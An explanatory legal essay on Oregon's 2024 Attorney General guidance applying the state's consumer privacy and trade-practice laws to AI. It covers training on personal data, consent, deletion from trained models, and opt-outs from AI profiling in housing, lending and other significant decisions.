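# Ellen Rosenblum's guidance on AI and personal data under Oregon's privacy laws

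## What the guidance is and which laws it applies

On 24 December 2024 Ellen Rosenblum, then Attorney General of Oregon, issued five pages of guidance for companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI). Oregon had no general AI statute, and she aimed to show that existing laws apply to AI. Lawyers in her department, the Oregon Department of Justice (Oregon DOJ), wrote the guidance, titled *What you should know about how Oregon's laws may affect your company's...* (2024). It covers four laws. The Unlawful Trade Practices Act (the Trade Practices Act) forbids businesses from deceiving consumers. The Oregon Consumer Privacy Act (the Privacy Act) gives people rights over the data that companies hold about them. The Oregon Consumer Information Protection Act (the Information Protection Act) deals with data security and breaches, and the Oregon Equality Act deals with discrimination.

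### Rosenblum and the origin of the Privacy Act

The guidance came out a week before Rosenblum left office. In *A Farewell Message from AG Rosenblum*, Rosenblum (2024) looked back on twelve and a half years as Attorney General and her earlier work as a federal prosecutor, trial judge and appeals judge. She published the message on 31 December, the day her successor, Dan Rayfield, took the oath.

In June 2019 Rosenblum convened a Consumer Privacy Task Force to work out a state law. It grew from about 30 participants to more than 150, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's testimony on the bill, *Oregon Consumer Privacy Act*. Its central group included two business associations, the Technology Association of Oregon and Oregon Business & Industry, and two civil liberties groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the ACLU of Oregon. The task force met every month for four years,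 the Oregon Department of Justice (2024) said when the law took effect.

Two legislators then sponsored the bill "at the request of Attorney General Ellen Rosenblum", according to the heading of the Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 619* (2023). The Senate passed it 23 to 2. The House then passed it unanimously on 23 June 2023, the same day the Oregon Department of Justice published *Oregon Legislature Passes AG Rosenblum's Long-Awaited Consumer Data Privacy Law* (2023). Governor Tina Kotek signed it on 18 July.

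The office that explained the Privacy Act to AI companies in 2024 had also led its drafting. The drafters do not seem to have thought much about AI. The enacted text, the Oregon Legislature's *SB 619* (2023), does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". Rosenblum wrote in her farewell that just as her office thought Oregon's privacy law was up to date, "along came the tsunami of AI".

Her best-known earlier step on AI was a 2023 letter she co-led, in which attorneys general from all 50 states asked Congress for a commission on the use of AI to exploit children, especially to make sexual abuse material. Her later guidance is for businesses. In a statement quoted in Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon attorney general issues advice to businesses on use of AI*, she called AI regulation "clearly a work in progress" and the guidance "just a starting point". She expected the guidance to need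 updating after the legislature's 2025 session.

### What the guidance contains

The guidance opens with a warning that AI is not "completely unregulated" in Oregon. The Oregon Department of Justice wrote it for businesses adopting AI, but much of the text concerns AI developers and their data suppliers. After a page and a half of background, it covers the laws one at a time. The Trade Practices Act comes first and gets the most space, with seven kinds of possible violation, including passing off a chatbot as a human. The Privacy Act follows with about a page, and the Information Protection Act and the Equality Act get a paragraph each. Although the Trade Practices Act gets the most space, the department's *All Media Releases* lists the announcement under the state's privacy law.

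In the background pages, the lawyers contrast AI with older, "deterministic" computing, in which a given input had one expected output. Machine learning is "probabilistic", so programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot can produce results nobody anticipated. The lawyers say this unpredictability raises concerns about fairness, accountability and trust.

The guidance attributes the privacy risk to the amount of data involved. AI systems "often rely on the collection and storage of vast amounts of personal ...", which raises the potential for breaches, unauthorized use of people's information and "pervasive surveillance". The guidance also warns that if even the maker of a tool cannot explain how the tool reached an answer, the person affected has little basis for challenging it.

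The argument from volume is the sounder of the two for privacy purposes. A model that scores applications normally gives the same application the same score each time, so it is quite predictable in the lawyers' sense, but it can still hold and leak as much personal data as a chatbot. The pages on the law apply the Information Protection Act to breaches and the Privacy Act to unauthorized use, but they don't return to the danger of surveillance.

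### AI as whatever passes the Turing Test

Oregon DOJ defines "artificial intelligence" only in a footnote on the first page, where it writes that the term is "not precisely defined" but covers "a variety of new products that pass the Turing Test". It describes this as a test of whether a machine's behavior is equivalent to or indistinguishable from a human's, and cites Alan Turing's 1950 paper. Turing's version tests conversation, with an interrogator exchanging written messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and trying to tell which is which.

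Most of the guidance's examples don't involve conversation. On the second page, a health system analyzes patient records to recommend diagnoses, a rental management company screens lease applications, and a small business reviews cover letters and résumés. Later examples include software that sets prices automatically and a mortgage approval system that turns down qualified applicants from certain neighborhoods. A tool that reads a lease application and returns a number could not take Turing's test, so the footnote, read literally, excludes systems that decide who gets a home or a loan.

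The lawyers probably had chatbots in mind when they wrote the footnote and a wider range of products in mind when they chose the examples. Their phrase about behavior "equivalent to" a human's could be read generously to cover a screening tool, which does work that a clerk used to do. But that reading would also cover a payroll program, which is the sort of deterministic computing that they distinguish from AI a few lines earlier.

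For personal data, the slip does little legal harm, because the Privacy Act's duties don't depend on whether a product counts as AI. They apply to "processing", which the Act defines as any operation on personal data, "automatically or otherwise", from collecting and storing to analyzing and deleting. A company that ranks its customers with a handwritten formula is processing their data, as is one that uses a neural network. The practical danger is that a manager who runs a scoring model could read the footnote, conclude that the guidance is only about other companies' products, and get the law wrong.

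### Whom the Privacy Act covers

The Privacy Act has applied to businesses since 1 July 2024. Charities and other organizations exempt from tax under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code had until 1 July 2025 to comply, half a year after the guidance appeared.

The Privacy Act defines a consumer as a person who lives in Oregon and is acting outside business and work. This excludes employees and job applicants, so the Act does not cover the guidance's résumé example. A controller decides, alone or with others, why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data for a controller, under a contract and on the controller's instructions.

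Suppose an online shop decides to answer customers through a chatbot and hires a vendor to run it. The shop is the controller and the vendor is a processor. If the vendor uses the customers' messages for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use, with a controller's duties. The legislature made the vendor's role a question of fact, so a contract that labels the vendor a processor does not settle it.

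Personal data is information that is linked, or could reasonably be linked, to a consumer or to a device in the consumer's household. The definition includes "derived data", so a model's guess about a person's health or income can count, as can facts the person typed in. It excludes "deidentified" data (data that can't reasonably be linked back to a person), data lawfully available through government records or widely distributed media, and data that a controller reasonably understands a consumer to have lawfully made public.

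Size matters too. The Privacy Act covers a company that does business in Oregon, or offers products or services to its residents, and that in a calendar year meets either of two conditions:

- it controls or processes the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers, not counting data it handles only to complete a payment;
- it controls or processes the personal data of at least 25,000 consumers and earns 25 percent or more of its gross revenue from selling personal data.

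The first threshold, 100,000 consumers, is roughly one Oregonian in forty. The Oregon Department of Justice told legislators that the thresholds were meant to exclude small businesses. According to the department's *Privacy Law FAQs for Businesses*, how a company obtained the data does not affect the count. An AI developer that buys records on 100,000 Oregonians is treated the same as one that collected them. The department may also add together the consumers of a parent company and its subsidiaries.

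Some organizations are exempt regardless of size, including public bodies, financial institutions and most insurers. Much data that federal law already governs, such as medical records under the health privacy law HIPAA, is also exempt.

The guidance mentions none of these numbers. Oregon DOJ's lawyers write that AI companies "may be subject" to the Privacy Act, and they refer to "entities covered by" it without explaining which those are. In the conclusion they go further and state that Oregon's existing laws "fully apply to AI models". That is too broad for the Privacy Act, because a startup with 20,000 Oregon users can train a model on their data and stay below both thresholds, even if it has duties under the other laws. The State of Oregon's *The Oregon Consumer Privacy Act* (2025), which the department helped to publish a year later, handles this better by asking businesses to assess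 first whether the Act applies to them.

House Bill 3875 has since removed the thresholds for motor vehicle manufacturers and their affiliates. The Privacy Act now covers any of them that control or process personal data from a consumer's use of a vehicle or any of its components, regardless of the number of consumers. The general exemptions still apply, according to the current text at Counsel Stack. Going by the dates in Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Oregon Consumer Privacy Act* (2026), the change took effect on 26 September 2025.

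HB 3875 has a modest practical reach. Perez (2025), the legislature's analyst, noted in *HB 3875 Staff Measure Summary* that most large carmakers already exceeded the threshold of 100,000 consumers. The bill adds smaller carmakers and affiliates that might have argued they held too little data on their own.

The Information Protection Act requires anyone who holds Oregonians' personal information, whatever their size, to protect it with reasonable safeguards. It can also require them to notify the people affected and the Attorney General after a security breach.

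### How much legal weight the guidance has

A state agency can adopt rules that bind companies only if the legislature has given it that power. The Privacy Act, as passed in SB 619, lets the Attorney General demand documents and testimony, inspect a company's written risk assessments and go to court, but not make rules. The section headings in Justia's *Chapter 646A* (2025) show no rulemaking power added since. None of the Privacy Act's nine section headings contains the word "rules", whereas the Information Protection Act, in the same chapter, has a section titled "Rules".

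The last paragraph of the guidance describes it as "helpful guidance" that the department's legal staff prepared, not as legal advice for any particular situation. Judges are free to read the statute differently, and the statute controls wherever it conflicts with the guidance.

Oregon DOJ is blunter about its FAQ, stating in a disclaimer that the answers do not interpret the law or reflect the Attorney General's views, and that "the statute controls" in any conflict. The FAQ and the statute differ on the second threshold, which is "over 25%" of revenue from data sales in the FAQ but 25 percent or more in the statute. A company at exactly 25 percent could read the FAQ and wrongly think itself exempt.

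Companies still have good reason to take the guidance seriously, because only the Attorney General can enforce the Privacy Act; consumers cannot sue under it. The guidance shows how the Attorney General's office understood the law in December 2024, but it does not guarantee how the office will act. The FAQ reserves "case-by-case enforcement determinations" to the department's Civil Enforcement Division, and a new Attorney General can take a different view.

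Rayfield's department has not withdrawn the guidance. It revised the FAQ to cover the carmaker law and the Privacy Act changes that took effect on 1 January 2026. But in August 2026, the FAQ's only answer to "Can we use generative Artificial Intelligence in our business?" was still to refer companies to page four of Rosenblum's document. The FAQ did not include the update she had expected. The question is also limited to generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, although page four also covers profiling in housing and lending decisions, so a landlord or lender with a scoring tool might never follow the link.

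## Training an AI model on Oregonians' personal data

Most of the guidance's rules on training are in two paragraphs on page four. The guidance applies the Privacy Act to generative AI because such systems "have ingested billions of words, images and other content", often including consumers' personal data.

A hypothetical fitness app has 150,000 users in Oregon, enough to bring the company behind it under the Privacy Act as a controller. For three years users have logged their runs and typed notes such as "asthma bad today". The only purpose the company's privacy notice gave for this data was to record workouts and show users their progress. Users also tapped a button to let the company store their health notes. The company now wants to use the logs and notes to train a coaching model that will suggest workouts to everyone.

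### Disclosure in the privacy notice

Citing section 646A.578 of the Oregon Revised Statutes, the Oregon Department of Justice wrote that developers that train on personal data "must clearly disclose this" in a privacy notice. The section doesn't mention training, but it requires a controller to specify its "express purposes" for collecting and processing personal data, in a notice that is "reasonably accessible, clear and meaningful". The department's conclusion follows because training is a kind of processing.

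It is less certain how specific the notice must be. A company might argue that a stock phrase like "to improve our services" covers training. The words "express" and "meaningful" weaken that argument, because a runner can't tell from the phrase that the company will train a model on her notes.

A controller may collect only the data it reasonably needs for its stated purposes, and it needs consent to go beyond them. A new fitness company that names model training as a purpose from its first day can therefore train on ordinary workout logs without asking users for consent. Users can't opt out of the training either, because the opt-out rights in the Oregon Revised Statutes' *ORS 646A.574 Consumer requests for personal data* (2023) cover only targeted advertising, the sale of data, and profiling for significant decisions such as loans and housing. A user who dislikes the training can leave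 the app or ask the company to delete her data.

Connecticut's disclosure rule is more direct. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 25-113* (2025), in force since 1 July 2026, a privacy notice must state whether the controller collects, uses or sells personal data to train large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, so a vague purpose isn't enough. The notice must also give the month and year of its last update, which makes unannounced changes easier to spot. Kim (2025), in *The Connecticut Data Privacy Act Gets an Overhaul (Again)*, listed the training statement among the act's minor changes. The rule is narrower than Oregon's guidance because it covers only large language models, and a coaching model that turns distances and heart rates into a schedule may not be one.

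### Consent for sensitive data

According to the guidance, a company must get "explicit consent" before using sensitive data to develop or train a model. The Oregon Revised Statutes require only "consent", at ORS 646A.578(2)(b), but the extra word makes little difference. *ORS 646A.570 Definitions* describes consent as an affirmative act that communicates "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous assent". Inaction does not count, and neither does a click that the company obtained through a screen designed to obscure or impair the person's choice. A company therefore would not get consent by posting a banner that treats continued use of an app as agreement to training.

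Personal data is sensitive if it falls into one of these groups:

- data that reveals racial or ethnic background, national origin, religious beliefs, a mental or physical condition or diagnosis, sexual orientation, transgender or nonbinary status, status as a crime victim, or citizenship or immigration status;
- any personal data of a child under 13;
- data that accurately places a person or their device, now or in the past, within a radius of 1,750 feet;
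- genetic or biometric data.

The asthma note is sensitive because it reveals a physical condition. A GPS map of someone's run is also sensitive, but an entry that reads "5 km, 31 minutes" normally isn't. Heart-rate logs are harder to classify, because they can look ordinary until someone finds an irregular rhythm. If the model infers that a named user has a heart problem, that inference is derived data and is sensitive even if the raw numbers were not.

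The company already has consent to store the health notes, but that consent doesn't cover training. Consent must be specific and informed, and the company didn't tell users about a coaching model when they tapped the button to agree. It must ask them again and leave out the notes of anyone who doesn't respond. For users it knows to be under 13, it must follow the federal children's privacy law, COPPA. It must also complete a data protection assessment before training starts.

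### Bought data sets

The lawyers write that a developer who buys or uses another company's data set for training "may be considered a 'controller'" and must then meet the same standards as the company that collected the data. They cite no section for this, but the definition of a controller supports them, because a developer who buys the app's workout logs and trains its own model on them has decided why and how to process the data.

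But the phrase "same standards" leaves unclear whose stated purposes limit the buyer. The statute compares a secondary use with the purposes that "the controller" specified, and the buyer is now a controller with its own privacy notice. If that notice lists model training, the buyer can argue that it is keeping to its stated purposes, even though none of the runners ever saw them. On the lawyers' reading, the buyer would be bound by the limits the app promised its users. That reading protects people better, but the statute doesn't clearly require it.

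The law is stricter for the seller. Oregon DOJ's FAQ gives the example of a restaurant that collects data only to complete online orders, and so can't sell it to data brokers without consent. By the same logic, the fitness company needs consent before it sells times and distances that it collected to show users their progress. If the data is sensitive, the buyer also needs the consumer's consent to process it.

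### Old data and new uses

Under the guidance, a company cannot legitimize training AI models on data it already holds by "retroactively or passively altering privacy notices or terms of use". It must obtain affirmative consent. The fitness company therefore could not just add "and to train AI models" to its privacy notice.

The section that the lawyers cite, ORS 646A.578(2)(a), doesn't mention retroactive changes. Unless the consumer consents, it forbids any use of personal data that isn't "reasonably necessary for and compatible with" the company's stated purposes. The lawyers' reading is stronger than the argument a company could make that editing the notice adds training to those purposes. If a company could add purposes whenever it liked, it would never need anyone's consent, and a user who merely fails to object to an edited notice hasn't consented, because the definition of consent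 excludes inaction. The Oregon Department of Justice also uses the "original privacy notice" as the baseline in its FAQ, and advises companies to change the notice "moving forward". The fitness company could therefore train on next year's times and distances under a new notice, while last year's remained subject to the old one.

These duties don't apply to an app too small for the Privacy Act to cover. But the lawyers warn that a company of any size may violate consumer protection law if it breaks its published promises about data.

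The guidance goes too far in requiring consent for "any new or secondary uses". The statute allows a new use without consent if it is reasonably necessary for and compatible with the stated purposes. Suppose the company studies old logs to find out why its app miscounts distance on treadmills. This is a new use of the data, but a workout app needs to count distance properly and few users would object, so the statute allows it without consent. Read literally, the guidance would require the company to ask 150,000 people first. The law firm blog Inside Privacy repeated the broad wording without comparing it with the statute. Oregon DOJ's own FAQ is worded more carefully, stating that companies "may need to get consent" when they use existing data in a different way.

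The best argument for the lawyers' wording is that training is seldom like the treadmill repair. People who keep a workout diary don't expect to supply material for a product, and a company can't easily remove their data from a finished model. A flat rule is also simpler for small businesses to follow. Those are good reasons for caution, but an agency can't use them to widen a statute.

The two tests probably give the same answer for the coaching model because the statute uses the word "and", so a use requires consent unless it is both reasonably necessary and compatible. Coaching seems compatible with recording workouts, but it doesn't seem reasonably necessary, since the app has recorded workouts for three years without it. The company could reply that "reasonably necessary" is a loose standard and that hardly any new feature would pass a strict one. Its position would be much stronger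 if the original notice had promised personal workout recommendations.

Connecticut's wording is easier on companies, since it requires consent only for a "material new purpose" that is neither reasonably necessary to nor compatible with the disclosed ones. A compatible but unnecessary use passes there and fails in Oregon. Connecticut also lists five things to take into account:

- what the consumer reasonably expected when the company collected the data;
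- how the new purpose relates to the old ones;
- the effect on the consumer;
- the relationship between consumer and company, and the context of collection;
- added safeguards such as encryption.

Kim traces these factors to privacy rules in Colorado and California, and through them to European law. Oregon has no such list, but a judge there could find Kim's factors useful. They would weigh against training on the asthma notes and be more favorable to training on times and distances.

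When a Connecticut company makes a retroactive material change to its privacy notice, it must notify the people affected and give them a reasonable chance to withdraw consent to materially different uses of data it has already collected. On its own, that requirement is an opt-out, so Oregon's guidance, which calls for affirmative consent, is stricter.

### Data that is already public

Suppose the company also trains its model to chat about running, using text copied from news sites, blogs and open forums. Much of that text may be outside the Privacy Act, whose definition of personal data excludes "widely distributed media" and anything a controller reasonably believes a consumer lawfully made public.

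A developer can make a strong case that the exclusion for publicly available information allows it to train on such data without consent. The exclusion is part of the definition of personal data, so the duties of notice, consent and deletion don't apply to anything it covers, even health data. If a runner describes her asthma on an open blog under her own name, she has made the fact public, and the company needn't ask before training on it. The guidance doesn't mention the exclusion, although its whole discussion of generative AI is based on the billions of words and images these systems have taken in.

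Still, the exclusion doesn't cover everything a web crawler can reach. The data must be lawfully available, which rules out a leaked medical file. When a teammate posts about the runner's injury, the runner has not made it public, so the developer has to rely on "widely distributed media", a term the Act doesn't define. A newspaper surely qualifies, but a forum with forty readers may not. A developer that copies a billion pages unread may also struggle to show what it "reasonably has understood" about any one of them. It could answer that the kind of site is enough to show this, since people who post on an open page know that anyone can read it.

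The exclusion probably removes published journalism and most of what people openly post about themselves. The Act still covers leaks and some of what people post about others in small or closed groups. The lawyers' statement that training data "often consists of consumers' personal data" is fair in everyday language, but it overstates how much of that data the Act covers.

Connecticut has narrowed its own exclusion for "publicly available" data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time's the Charm* (2026) explains that a new act removes several kinds of data from this category, including information made by combining public and personal data, and some information that consumers put on publicly accessible websites. People can also demand deletion of certain profiles built from public information, and of inferences drawn from them. The changes took effect on 1 October 2026, as the Connecticut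 Attorney General's *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026) had announced two weeks earlier. Oregon's definition has no comparable exceptions.

### The exemption for internal research

The fitness company's lawyers would probably rely most on an exemption in the Privacy Act. According to the text at Counsel Stack, the Act does not prohibit a controller or processor from "conducting internal research to develop, improve or repair products, services or technology". The guidance leaves out this exemption too.

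The plain wording favors the company, because a coaching model is a product and training is how engineers develop one. The exemption applies to the whole Act and has no exception for sensitive data, so on this reading the company could train on the asthma notes without asking. The legislature also could have excluded model training but did not. A neighboring exemption for internal operations that a consumer may reasonably anticipate might also cover some training on ordinary logs.

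The counterargument is that under this reading, a software company would need consent for hardly any secondary use of personal data, because nearly everything it does with data it has already collected develops or improves a product. "Internal research" is also an odd description of building a model and releasing it to the public. The Act also requires exempt processing to be reasonably necessary, proportionate and limited to its purpose, and the controller has the burden of proving that the processing qualifies for the exemption.

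Those limits suggest that the company could probably justify in court testing a sample of workout logs in-house to find out whether a coaching model is feasible. It would have much more trouble justifying the use of every user's health notes in a model that it sells, particularly if times and distances would work nearly as well. But the Act does not define "internal research", and the developer's reading deserves serious consideration. Of the three weak points in the guidance, this is the one that could undo most of its training rules.

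New Jersey, whose privacy law has an almost identical exemption, tried to settle the same question by regulation. In June 2025 the state's Division of Consumer Affairs proposed that using data to train AI should not count as internal research unless the consumer had affirmatively consented, according to WilmerHale's *New Jersey Announces Proposed Rules under the State's Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025). The proposal drew about 50 comments, and industry groups objected to the limit on training. It expired on 2 June 2026 because the division had not adopted it within a year, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New Jersey's Proposed Data Privacy Regulations Have Expired* (2026). To adopt such a rule now, the division would have to publish a new proposal and take comments again.

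A developer in Oregon could argue that New Jersey's regulators wanted a special rule because the ordinary wording covers training. An opponent could answer that the regulators were only spelling out what "research" already meant. Oregon's Attorney General can't issue a similar rule, because the Privacy Act gives the office no power to make rules, so the question is left to the legislature or the courts.

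### Withdrawal and deletion once a model exists

A company must give people a way to withdraw consent, and must stop processing their data within 15 days of receiving the withdrawal. The guidance states this correctly but leaves out two details of ORS 646A.578(1)(d). Withdrawing must be at least as easy as consenting was, and the company must stop "as soon as is practicable", with 15 days as the maximum. The right helps only where the company relied on consent, so it doesn't help a user whose times and distances the company used for training under the original notice.

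The right to deletion is broader, and lets a consumer require a controller to delete data she provided, data it obtained elsewhere, and derived data. *ORS 646A.576 Method for requesting personal data* gives the controller 45 days to respond, plus another 45 if needed. Oregon DOJ's FAQ says the duty covers "back end" data as well as what people see in their accounts, so it applies to copies in a training file.

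Personal data is hard to remove from a finished model. During training, software repeatedly makes small adjustments to the model's internal numbers, called weights. One runner's logs slightly change a great many weights, and other people's logs then change the same weights again. Afterwards, no single weight holds her data, and deleting her logs from the training file does not change the weights.

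The most reliable remedy is to retrain the model without her data. Retraining might take hours for a small coaching model, but it can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. Engineers can lower the cost by splitting the training data among several smaller models, so that they need to retrain only one. "Machine unlearning" methods instead adjust a finished model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never been trained on the data. These methods cost less, but their success is hard to verify, because a model may stop producing a fact in answer to one question and still produce it when someone rewords the question. An output filter costs even less, but it doesn't remove the data from the weights.

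How much of this the law requires depends on whether the weights contain personal data, meaning data reasonably linkable to a consumer. The company would argue that they don't, because its model has blended the habits of 150,000 people and nobody could pick out one runner. It would then have to delete her stored records and keep her out of the next training run, but it could go on using the model. That argument seems right for a model trained on times and distances. It is much less convincing for a language model trained on typed notes, because such models sometimes memorize unusual passages and repeat them word for word. If the model can reproduce a named user's note about her asthma, it is hard to deny that the company still stores the note, and storing counts as processing under the Act. The company might then have to withdraw the model within 15 days.

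Two other provisions could help a company refuse a request. The Oregon Revised Statutes' *ORS 646A.583 Controller's use of deidentified data* (2023) lets a controller refuse if it can't reasonably connect the request with personal data, or could do so only with unreasonable effort. This applies only if the controller also doesn't use the data to recognize or respond to that person, and doesn't sell it or voluntarily disclose it to third parties. The fitness company can't rely on this exemption for its account records, because it uses them to respond to each user, but it might try to rely on it for the model's weights.

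The other provision benefits companies that buy data. A controller that got a consumer's data from someone else can keep it after a deletion request if it then uses the data only for exempt purposes. Internal research is an exempt purpose. If that exemption covers training, a developer that bought the runner's logs could keep them and continue training on them after she asked for their deletion.

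The guidance requires only that companies "consider how to respect" deletion rights when they use AI models. The statute is stricter and lets a consumer "require" deletion. A memorandum of 25 February 2026 from Connecticut's Attorney General, William Tong, is also stricter than the guidance. *Old Dog, New Tricks* (Charfoos and Reed, 2026) summarizes it as requiring companies to be able to honor access, deletion and opt-out rights even when the data is already part of an AI system.

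The fitness company can avoid most of the problem by keeping health notes out of training. It can store them in an ordinary database and have the model look up a user's notes only while coaching her. If she asks for deletion, the company can erase her entries without changing the model.

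## Using AI to make significant decisions about people

In one sentence on page four of the guidance, the Oregon Department of Justice wrote that consumers must have the opportunity to opt out of AI profiling in decisions with "legal or similarly significant impacts like housing, education, or lending". The Privacy Act gives them that right at ORS 646A.574(1)(d)(C), but it also exempts most lenders, most schools and some of the data that landlords use. The guidance doesn't mention those exemptions.

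### What counts as profiling for a significant decision

Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate, analyze or predict an identifiable consumer's "economic circumstances, health, personal preferences, interests, reliability, behavior, location or movements". A consumer can opt out of it when it is "in furtherance of" a significant decision, which the Act defines as one that results in providing or denying any of the following:

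- financial or lending services;
- housing;
- insurance;
- enrollment in education or an educational opportunity;
- criminal justice;
- employment opportunities;
- health care services;
- access to essential goods and services.

The statute's list of significant decisions has no catch-all, although the Oregon Department of Justice's *Privacy Law FAQs for Consumers* adds "other decisions that produce effects of similar significance". The list also covers only decisions to provide or deny something, so a supermarket that uses a shopper's profile to charge her more for milk is probably not making a significant decision, unless the price is so high that it amounts to a refusal.

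### A landlord that scores applicants

Suppose a private landlord holds data on 120,000 Oregonians, counting tenants, former tenants, applicants and people who have browsed its listings. That is enough for the Privacy Act to apply. The landlord has built an AI model from its own payment records that scores each new applicant from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to pay rent on time. A leasing agent looks at the score and accepts or rejects the applicant.

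An applicant can opt out because the score predicts reliability and the decision concerns housing. This right applies even though a leasing agent takes part in the decision, because profiling can be "in furtherance of" a decision that a person makes. It would still apply if the landlord replaced the model with a spreadsheet that divides income by rent, since that is also automated processing that evaluates someone's economic circumstances.

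The landlord's privacy notice must include a "clear and conspicuous description" of the scoring and a procedure for opting out. The landlord must also link to a web page where applicants can opt out. It can't require applicants to open an account or prove their identity to opt out, though it may ask for enough information to find their applications. It can deny a request that it reasonably believes is fraudulent if it has documented that belief and tells the applicant.

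An applicant can have an agent, such as a privacy service, opt out for her. A signal that she sets once in her browser is less useful. Companies have had to honor these signals since 1 January 2026, but the current Oregon Revised Statutes require this only for data sales and targeted advertising. The Oregon Department of Justice's *How to Protect Your Privacy with Universal Opt-Out* (2026) could mislead a hurried reader on this point, because it mentions the right to opt out of "some types of profiling" just before it introduces the signal and explains only afterwards that the signal covers sales and advertising.

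The landlord must answer an opt-out request "without undue delay" and within 45 days, or 90 with an extension, as with deletion requests. If it refuses, the applicant can appeal to the landlord, which has 45 days to decide and must then tell her how to complain to the Attorney General. These periods work better for mailing lists than for apartments, which a landlord may fill within a week. The Act doesn't require the landlord to hold the apartment while it considers the request. The applicant could argue that any delay is "undue" if it outlasts the vacancy, and that seems right. But to opt out in time, she has to know about the scoring before it happens, and the Act requires the warning to be in the privacy notice, not on the application form.

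If she opts out in time, the landlord can't reject her for it, because the Act forbids controllers from denying goods or services to people who use their rights. In practice, a leasing agent will have to read her file.

Under the Act, a rental applicant who learns only after a rejection that an AI model scored her has no right to an explanation or to have a person reconsider the decision. Oregon Public Law's *Consumer requests for personal data* lists rights that would let her get a copy of her data, which should include the score because it is derived data. She could also have the landlord correct an eviction record that belongs to someone else with the same name. But the landlord doesn't have to decide again after correcting the record, or reveal trade secrets, which may include how the model weighs each fact.

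The Oregon Department of Justice's *Enforcement Report* (2025) tells companies to provide "some human intervention" in handling privacy issues. In its example, a consumer mistyped a birthdate, which marked the account as a young child's, and couldn't get past the company's automated help to fix it. This expectation concerns requests about data, so it wouldn't help an applicant who wants a person to reconsider her rejection.

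### What remains of "housing, education, or lending"

Housing is the strongest of the guidance's three examples, but a landlord could try to claim several exemptions, the most important of which covers credit reporting. According to the text at Counsel Stack, the Privacy Act doesn't apply when a credit-reporting company, its data suppliers or a business using its reports uses information to evaluate a person's creditworthiness, character or "mode of living", provided it strictly follows the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act.

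Reports from tenant-screening companies normally fall under that federal law. A landlord that buys a score from such a company can therefore probably ignore the opt-out, while one that builds its own model from its own records probably can't. It is unclear whether the opt-out applies to a model that combines a bought credit report with other data, such as the applicant's behavior on the landlord's website. The federal law does require the landlord to tell rejected applicants which company supplied the report, and it lets applicants dispute errors in it.

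The Act exempts information processed solely to enable "an individual's contractual relationship with a business entity". The legislature seems to have had independent contractors in mind, because the neighboring items concern employees, company directors, staff benefits and emergency contacts. The landlord could also argue that the exemption covers tenants' information, since a lease is a contract and many landlords are business entities. But nearly every customer has a contract with a business, so this reading would leave little for the Act to cover.

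A better argument is that the Act does not prohibit "negotiating, entering into or performing a contract with a consumer", or providing a service she specifically requests. The landlord would have to prove that scoring is reasonably necessary and proportionate for that purpose, and landlords chose tenants without AI for a long time. Loans and insurance policies are also contracts, so a broad reading would defeat the opt-out for most of the decisions on the statutory list. A court would probably reject that reading, but the Act's wording does not rule it out.

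The opt-out covers much less of lending. Banks and credit unions are exempt as institutions, and so is information that anyone handles under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial-privacy law, which also covers mortgage companies and other non-bank lenders. The opt-out may still apply when such a lender uses purchased browsing histories to choose which non-customers receive loan offers, though it's debatable whether leaving someone off a mailing list counts as denying them a loan. The guidance's mortgage example would almost certainly be exempt, but it appears under the Equality Act, which provides a separate way to challenge biased outcomes.

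The Act exempts public universities and school districts as public bodies, and it exempts student records that schools handle under the federal law FERPA. FERPA doesn't protect applicants who never enroll, so a private college that scores applicants might have to offer an opt-out, but few private colleges hold data on 100,000 Oregonians. A national testing or scholarship organization that used AI to rank Oregon students for scholarships is a more likely case, and could well fall under the Act. EPIC and Consumer Reports (2025), two advocacy groups writing to Oregon legislators, cited New York's finding that the College Board improperly sold data on more than 237,000 New York students in 2019. Colleges and scholarship programs bought such data to recruit students.

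The guidance's hiring and health care examples fit the Act less well. The Act excludes job applicants and exempts employment data, even though its list of significant decisions includes "employment opportunities". That entry may still cover someone who isn't applying for a job, such as a person whose online habits a recruiting firm scores before deciding whether to contact her. In the health care example, the health system's patient records are mostly exempt as HIPAA data, and a diagnostic recommendation isn't by itself a decision to provide or deny care.

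Insurers are exempt too, but the companies that supply them with scores may not be. EPIC and Consumer Reports described a Texas lawsuit alleging that Arity, a data broker owned by the insurer Allstate, secretly collected driving data that insurers sometimes used to raise people's premiums or deny them coverage. Oregon's law exempts certain affiliates of financial institutions, but its exemption for insurers does not mention affiliates. An Oregon driver might therefore be able to opt out of a broker's scoring, unless the broker works strictly under the credit-reporting law.

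These exemptions affect many of the people who complain. In the Privacy Act's first year, the Oregon Department of Justice received 130 complaints relevant to the Act and took no further action on 39 of them because they concerned exempt organizations or data.

### Data protection assessments

Opt-outs depend on individuals noticing that a company is profiling them. The Act also requires the company to examine its own plans, by writing a data protection assessment for any processing that presents a "heightened risk of harm" to a consumer. It names four such activities: targeted advertising, processing sensitive data, selling personal data, and profiling that carries a reasonably foreseeable risk of one of these harms:

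- unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, or an unlawful disparate impact on them;
- financial, physical or reputational injury;
- an intrusion on private affairs that would offend a reasonable person;
- other substantial injury.

The landlord's scoring easily meets the last of the four triggers. A wrong score can keep someone from getting a home, and a model trained on data about past tenants may give lower scores to applicants from some ethnic groups.

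The assessment must weigh the benefits to the company, the consumer, other stakeholders and the public against the risks to the consumer, taking safeguards into account. The company must keep it for at least five years. The Attorney General can demand it if it is relevant to an investigation, but it is otherwise confidential and exempt from public records requests, so a rejected applicant can't use one to find out how the landlord judged the risks. One assessment can cover several similar activities, and an assessment written for another state's law meets Oregon's requirement if it is reasonably similar.

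In June 2024 Oregon DOJ published a seven-part checklist, in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Data Protection Assessment Guidelines for Businesses*. The landlord might work through it like this:

1. Need: it wants to fill apartments faster and reduce unpaid rent.
2. Benefit: it loses less money and applicants get quicker answers, but the intended effect on some of them is a refusal.
3. Nature: it lists the data it uses, such as income, rental history and eviction records, along with how many people apply, where they live, who else receives the data and when it deletes the data.
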